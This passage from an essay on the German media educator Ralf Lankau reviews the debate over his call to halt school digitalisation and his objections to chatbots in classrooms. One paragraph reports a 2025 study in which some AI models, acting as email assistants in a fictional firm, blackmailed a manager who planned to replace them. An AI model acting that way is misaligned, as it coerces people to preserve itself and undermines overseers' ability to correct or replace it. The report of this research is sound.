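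The group objects that the call reduces the question of how to use media well to a choice between all and nothing, and that it equates media with screens. Day-care centres also use digital microscopes, cameras and microphones. In one example, children go into the woods together and photograph leaves and fruit for a memory game. One danger of screens listed in the call is that they displace physical activity, which this clearly doesn't do. In another example, children make collages to understand compound nouns such as *Handschuh* ("glove", literally "hand shoe").

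These examples describe a practice quite unlike a child using an app alone. They are weaker as evidence of learning, because the group bases its reports of longer concentration and better understanding on experience and cites no measurements. The group does not want a moratorium, and its demands include media education in the basic training of all teachers and day-care staff and a quality seal for commercial products.

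In *Schieflagen. Zum Moratorium Digitalisierung und frühkindliche Medienerziehung* (2023), the media researcher Petra Missomelius examines the signatories as well as the text. She notes that some no longer do research and that others have been known for decades for attacking media of every kind or for radical views based on anthroposophy, the spiritual teaching behind Waldorf schools. The signatories' backgrounds matter because the call appeals to the authority of "scientists", while few of them study how children learn with digital media. This doesn't make their claims false.

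Her criticism of the evidence is more convincing. She finds that the call uses the parts of its sources that support its main message and omits those that would make the sources look more ambivalent. For example, it leaves out the UNESCO report's distinction between settings for different ages. She also rejects the idea that devices are about to replace teachers, and points out that the ministers' 2016 strategy already gave pedagogy priority over technology. According to studies she cites, day-care centres provide hardly any media education, so stopping it there is less urgent.

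Missomelius nevertheless shares some of Lankau's aims. She considers the criticism of mass hardware purchases partly justified and would rather spend the money on teachers, training, smaller classes and buildings. She wants children protected from companies that collect their data, and thinks the call contains too little about commercial exploitation. The Swiss computer science educator Beat Döbeli Honegger was less generous, describing the text as a string of straw-man arguments.

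Hans-Jürgen Elschenbroich, who had already answered Lankau's book with examples from mathematics, wrote a comment on the call in early 2024. He points out that the headline is sweeping, while the text asks for a halt at least up to Year 6. His main objection is that the signatories confuse screen time at home with screen time at school. He attributes most of the harm they cite to hours of games and videos at home, where, according to an industry survey, 36 per cent of children aged six to nine have their own tablet. In his experience, schools use tablets so rarely that this use can hardly be the cause. He argues that a school ban would not change private use and would remove a place where children could learn to handle it.

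This is the strongest reply to the call's health evidence. It is less effective against the claim that children learn to read better from paper. That claim concerns lessons, and the German critics of the Karolinska statement partly accept it.

### How the signatories answered

Lankau defended the call on his futur iii website on 2 December 2023, after a critical radio commentary. Three days later he gave the interview that the Allgemeine Zeitung printed as *Keine Tablets mehr an Grundschulen?* (2023). He agreed when the interviewer suggested that he wasn't against digital media in general. He said qualified teachers should once again decide which media to use, depending on the subject, the age and the class.

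In the same interview he said that neither day-care centres nor primary schools need screen media, and that primary schools should stay free of digital technology. This conflicts with his demand that the decision belong to the teacher, since a primary teacher may decide to use a tablet. Lankau justifies the stricter rule by arguing that children have to move from picture books to pages with only letters and learn to form their own images from the words, which films don't require. This is a reason to read a great deal in primary school, but it doesn't rule out using a microphone or a digital microscope for an hour.

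He also said that vendors, not educators, had wanted digital technology in schools and day-care centres. But he mentioned a recent meeting with media educators who would use digital media from day-care onward. Commercial interests may well have led the push, but some educators supported it too.

Ysette Weiss, a signatory who teaches mathematics education in Mainz, gave a more theoretical answer in *Tätigkeitstheoretische Anmerkungen zur Diskussion um das Moratorium der Digitalisierung* (Weiss, 2024). It responds to a heise online commentary that had called the signatories questionable. Weiss found that many of the 119 posts below the commentary criticised this attack, though forum posters are not a representative sample.

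Weiss separates media, meaning systems of information and communication, from tools that serve a particular purpose. She argues that a society should decide democratically about its media. To judge a tool, one has to compare what pupils do with it to what they would do with an alternative. Pupils show understanding when they can replace the tool with another, while those who only copy a sequence of clicks may understand little. Her standard is demanding and sensible, and Elschenbroich could accept most of it, but it leads to decisions about individual lessons rather than a general halt.

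The call also had outside support from *Das Goetheanum*, the weekly of the anthroposophical movement. Its article *Moratorium on Digital Education* reported the call's claims favourably and directed readers to the page where they could sign. The Catholic parents' association, Katholische Elternschaft Deutschlands, took no side in its issue *Schule und Digitalisierung* (2024), which prints the call and the GMK's reply one after the other. The association's chairwoman wrote that the call had met with both criticism and approval and had prompted the association to examine the subject.

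### Phones and tablets since the call

That special issue is one of the few effects clearly linked to the call. Lankau's website also helped the Swedish statement reach German readers. By July 2023 the site had a German translation, which GMK and the researchers writing for Campus Schulmanagement cite. Those researchers consider the statement, rather than the GBW's call, a main catalyst of the German debate.

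The ministers did not adopt the moratorium. In December 2024 the federal government and the states agreed on the outlines of a second DigitalPakt, which would include more money for school equipment. It was to be worth five billion euros up to 2030, with each side paying half.

Rules on private phones in schools became stricter. UNESCO had counted bans in almost a sixth of the world's countries in 2023, and several German states followed in 2025. Bremen banned phone use at school up to Year 10, and Hesse has largely prohibited it since August 2025, with exceptions for lessons. In January 2025 Zierer, a signatory of the moratorium call, and two co-authors had called for a smartphone ban in lower and middle school and opposed giving every pupil a tablet, according to Universität Augsburg's *Planvolle Digitalisierung statt digitaler Planlosigkeit* (2025). This doesn't show that he or the moratorium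 call changed a law. The phone rules also don't settle the main dispute, because they cover devices that pupils bring from home, while the moratorium was about technology that schools introduce.

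## AI in the classroom and the school technology he would accept

Lankau's doubts about artificial intelligence begin with its name. In *Autonomie des Menschen versus autonome Systeme*, Lankau (2020) wrote of "so-called artificial intelligence", which he shortened to sKI, the s standing for *sogenannte*. He explained why in an essay for the Humanistische Union, a German civil-rights association. According to *IT in Schulen*, researchers at the 1956 Dartmouth conference had proposed the term "complex information processing", but John McCarthy got his own term accepted, which had already helped him in grant applications.

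Lankau sees AI as a new label for cybernetics, the study of control through feedback. His example is the thermostat, which measures a room's temperature, compares it with a target and opens or closes a valve. He objects to software that regulates pupils in the same way.

His fullest text on chatbots is a second essay for the Humanistische Union, from about June 2023. Lankau (2023) also published parts of it word for word elsewhere. The *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* reported his views that year under the headline "ChatGPT in school is a waste of time", according to a footnote in *Sprachmodelle im Schulunterricht*. In 2025 he wrote about the path to the data economy from Jeremy Bentham's panopticon, a prison whose inmates never know when a guard is watching.

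### What he says machines cannot do

In the 2023 essay, Lankau writes that computers have no consciousness, will or intentions and can neither reflect nor decide. Every action must already exist as program code, and a computer can process only right and wrong, or one and zero. He describes language models as "stochastic parrots" that mix correct and false phrases and repeat whatever is statistically possible, but he calls the range of things they can do impressive.

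The claim about program code was already wrong in 2023. Programmers write the code that trains a language model, but they don't write its answers. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the model predicts text well, and its behaviour comes from those numbers. The remark about ones and zeros confuses how data is stored with what it represents. A black-and-white photograph in GIMP is also stored as ones and zeros, yet each pixel can be any of 256 shades of grey.

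Lankau contradicts himself here, because a footnote in the same essay calls chatbots black boxes that not even their developers understand. The footnote is closer to the truth. Developers can explain how they train a model, but they still only partly understand how it arrives at a particular answer.

The parrot comparison has not held up. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. The problems were new, so the models can't have repeated the solutions from their training texts.

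His warning about false answers is still partly right. Chatbots have become much more accurate since 2023, but they still make mistakes, and a wrong answer can sound as confident as a correct one. A pupil who is new to a subject will find it hard to tell them apart.

Whether a machine could be conscious is disputed. Lankau also complains that the field defines intelligence so narrowly that machines can simulate it. But if intelligence is defined as something only humans can have, nothing a machine does could count as evidence against his view, and the definition doesn't help a school judge what the software can do.

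He is also sure that machines themselves pose no danger. He writes that stories about machines seizing power distract from the business interests behind them. He was less sure when he compared computer networks to the Golem, the artificial being of Jewish legend, a helpful tool with the loss of control built in (Lankau, 2016). That earlier view fits later tests better. For *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested 16 models from several companies as email assistants in a fictional firm. In some runs, models blackmailed a manager who was about to replace them. One can call this a control problem without believing that the models have a will.

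### Why a better chatbot doesn't answer him

Most of Lankau's objections to chatbots in school apply however good the chatbots are. He writes that pupils hand over thinking, research and wording to them, although the purpose of lessons was once to learn to think for oneself. A pupil who hands in a chatbot's essay has practised no more if the essay is flawless than if it is bad, and has less reason to check it, so this objection, if anything, gets stronger as chatbots improve.

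An experiment with nearly a thousand high-school pupils in Turkey supports him (Bastani et al., 2025, *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*). Pupils who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better in the exercises than pupils without one, but 17 per cent worse in a later exam where nobody had help. A second version that gave hints instead of solutions largely avoided this harm, though its users did no better in the exam than pupils who had practised without AI.

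Joscha Falck, who trains teachers, advises schools against freely available chatbots in *KI-Lernbegleitung als Schulentwicklungsaufgabe* (2026). He recommends assistants with fixed instructions about when and how much to help, so that pupils still do the thinking. This works as long as pupils use the school's assistant, but at home they can use any other.

One of Lankau's educational arguments, that you can't have a discussion with a machine, depends on what machines can do, and millions of people now have such discussions. Torsten Steinhoff, who researches the teaching of German, told the parliament of North Rhine-Westphalia that AI has ended the human monopoly on producing and receiving language (Steinhoff (2026), in *Stellungnahme zur Anhörung des Ausschusses für Schule und Bildung*). Lankau's demand for a human counterpart is more convincing where he relies on trust, attachment and the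 community of a class. A chatbot can explain fractions at any hour, but it isn't responsible for the child. People who are open to AI can share this view. The education researcher Isabell van Ackeren-Mindl, in *Schriftliche Stellungnahme im Rahmen der Enquetekommission „Künstliche Intelligenz*, treats the teacher's role and social interaction in school as fixed.

### Profiles and missing teachers

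His fears about data also don't depend on how good the AI's answers are. A pupil logs in with a personal ID, and the tablet supplies data on learning and behaviour in real time. Its camera and microphone can also record emotions. He argues that this data, combined with browsing histories and data from other apps, makes a profile that companies can use to influence the pupil, gently through nudges or more heavily through advertising and propaganda.

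There is some evidence on how well such steering works, but only for adults and politics. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, had nearly 77,000 people in Britain talk to chatbots about political issues. Chatbots that packed their answers with factual claims were the most persuasive, while tailoring the arguments to personal data added little. The study did not test hidden nudges, but Lankau may have overestimated how much a profile adds in a conversation and underestimated how persuasive a chatbot can be just by arguing well.

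Lankau wants a ban on "learning surveillance" of children before the European Union protects employees from surveillance at work. EU law later met part of this demand. Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned systems that infer people's emotions in schools and workplaces, except for medical or safety reasons, but it does not ban learning analytics.

In *IT in Schulen*, Lankau writes that AI "learning companions" are supposed to stand in for missing teachers, at least in the long run. He put the shortage at about 14,000 posts and cited forecasts of up to 40,000. Advocates of AI reject the idea. One of the ten demands of the Friedrich-Naumann-Stiftung (2025), a liberal foundation that wants far more AI in schools, is that AI should not replace teachers.

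AI may first take over teachers' grading decisions rather than their jobs. According to News4teachers' *KI im Schulalltag* (2026), some teachers already let AI give grades without checking them. Digitalcourage, a digital-rights group, demands that measuring and grading stay in human hands, and Lankau would probably agree.

### A school network without a return channel

Lankau accepts computers in schools. In the 2023 essay he describes a set-up with only open-source software and Linux as the operating system. No pupil data go to vendors, and nobody compiles learning profiles. Users control their data and can delete them. Teachers use the computer as a tool when it helps the lesson.

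A class of fourteen-year-olds in such a school could write short stories and design the covers. A pupil opens Inkscape, one of the programs in Lankau's Offenburg workshop, and starts with an empty page. She draws, tries out lettering and saves the file on the school's server. The teacher looks at the cover with her and asks why the title is so small. At the end of the year she takes the file home and the school deletes its copy. If she logged in to a learning platform with analytics instead, the software would give her a task, record her answer and the time she needed, and calculate what to show her next.

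Lankau's argument here clearly reflects his teaching of interaction design, which involves deciding what a user notices first and is likely to click. In *IT in Schulen* he points out that screen design can steer what users react to. A large coloured button, a preselected answer or a badge for daily use makes one action more likely than another, whether the designer wants to help or to sell. His years of teaching this give him good reason to ask who designed a program and why, even when it looks harmless.

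Lankau's own staffing figures are a problem for the plan. He calculates that giving each of eleven million pupils a device would require 27,500 technician posts at one per 400 devices, or over 36,600 at one per 300, which he considers more realistic. He uses these numbers to argue against the equipment programmes, but Linux computers need maintenance too, and a school that runs its own server can't leave that work to a cloud company. The plan makes sense only with far fewer devices. At one technician per 300 devices, a school with 600 pupils needs two technicians if every pupil has a device, but only a fifth of a post if the pupils share two sets of 30 computers.

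This set-up leaves room for AI, although Lankau calls ChatGPT unsuitable for lessons in the same essay. He writes that teachers and pupils must be able to control the IT and AI they use, rather than be controlled by it. A school can download an open-weight model, whose weights (the numbers learned in training) are public, and run it on its own server without sending anything to a company. This meets his conditions on data but does not fully meet his demand for transparent algorithms, since developers rarely publish the training data and nobody can work out a model's behaviour from its weights.

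### Maturity or competence

*Mündigkeit*, the second half of Lankau's word *Medienmündigkeit*, is Kant's term for the ability to use one's own understanding without someone else's guidance. In German curricula, a competence is an ability that a school can list, train and test. Lankau wants language, mathematics, philosophy, music and art for everyone, with computer science as an option for those interested. In 2023 he expected that people would soon instruct bots to write many texts and programs instead of writing them themselves, and would need a large vocabulary and exact, logical sentences to do it. He even quotes with approval a 2018 remark by Andreas Schleicher of the OECD that pupils might wonder before they left school what programming had once been.

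The state education ministers took a different approach. On 19 October 2026 they added AI to their 2016 framework, according to their press release in bildungsklick's *Was Schüler:innen im Umgang mit KI können sollen*. The six areas of competence remain, and each now includes AI. Pupils should learn to check AI-generated content for errors and bias, disclose what they made with AI, and deal with data protection, deepfakes and disinformation. The Bavarian minister Anna Stolz, who chairs the ministers' conference, said pupils must know how to use AI sensibly and where its limits are. She also promised teachers practical help.

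One argument for this policy is that pupils already use AI. The Friedrich-Naumann-Stiftung describes them solving maths problems with DeepSeek and improving their essays with DeepL. If schools stay out of it, children learn about AI from friends and vendors, and those whose parents can show them how to check an answer have an advantage. Quentin Gärtner (2026) told the parliament of North Rhine-Westphalia that pupils who don't learn early to use AI critically leave school unprepared, which he considers a danger to democracy and to Germany's future prospects. Heinemann, writing from the left, had made a similar point about computers in *Digitalpakt und die Folgen* (2019). He called it arrogant and elitist for education policy to disregard the usefulness of what pupils learn, because pupils rightly expect school to help them find a good job.

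Lankau could accept many of the ministers' aims, since judging a text and protecting one's data are part of *Medienmündigkeit*. They disagree mainly about the age at which pupils should start using AI and what they should learn first. A primary teacher can print out three chatbot answers and have the class find the mistake, so the children don't need to use a chatbot themselves. For sixteen-year-olds, the ministers have the better argument. Current models make rare and irregular errors, and pupils will learn to expect these more easily by using the models with a teacher present than by hearing about them.

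Other critics question AI lessons and the training for them. News4teachers' *Alle reden über mehr "KI-Kompetenz" in der Schule* (2026) reports on an education researcher who considers the concept of AI competence problematic. Gesellschaft für Bildung und Wissen's *Künstliche Intelligenz und der Bildungsauftrag von Schulen* (2026), which refers readers to Lankau's texts of 2025, argues that pupils should understand how AI works and objects mainly to who does the training. North Rhine-Westphalia's AI courses for teachers run through a Microsoft programme that repeatedly directs them to the company's assistant, Copilot. The text also points out that textbooks need state approval, while nobody can approve in advance what a chatbot will write for a pupil. These objections are reasons to keep the training and the choice of tools in public hands, not to drop the framework.

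### Reading first

For small children, Lankau's alternative is mostly paper. In the 2023 essay he also argues for moving from picture books to plain text, and adds, "as an art educator", that children can draw, paint or model what they imagine while reading. He jokes that if this kind of imagination needs an English name, it could be "Active Mind Reality". He thinks films show children only what others have imagined. This is a little unfair to films, since children also draw and act out what they have seen in them.

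He also plans to promote reading as a volunteer in his retirement, though Hochschule Offenburg names no school or project. His other plan is to develop new approaches to digital literacy. That work will probably begin with reading as well, because in the 2023 essay he expects people to need a good command of their own language to instruct chatbots.
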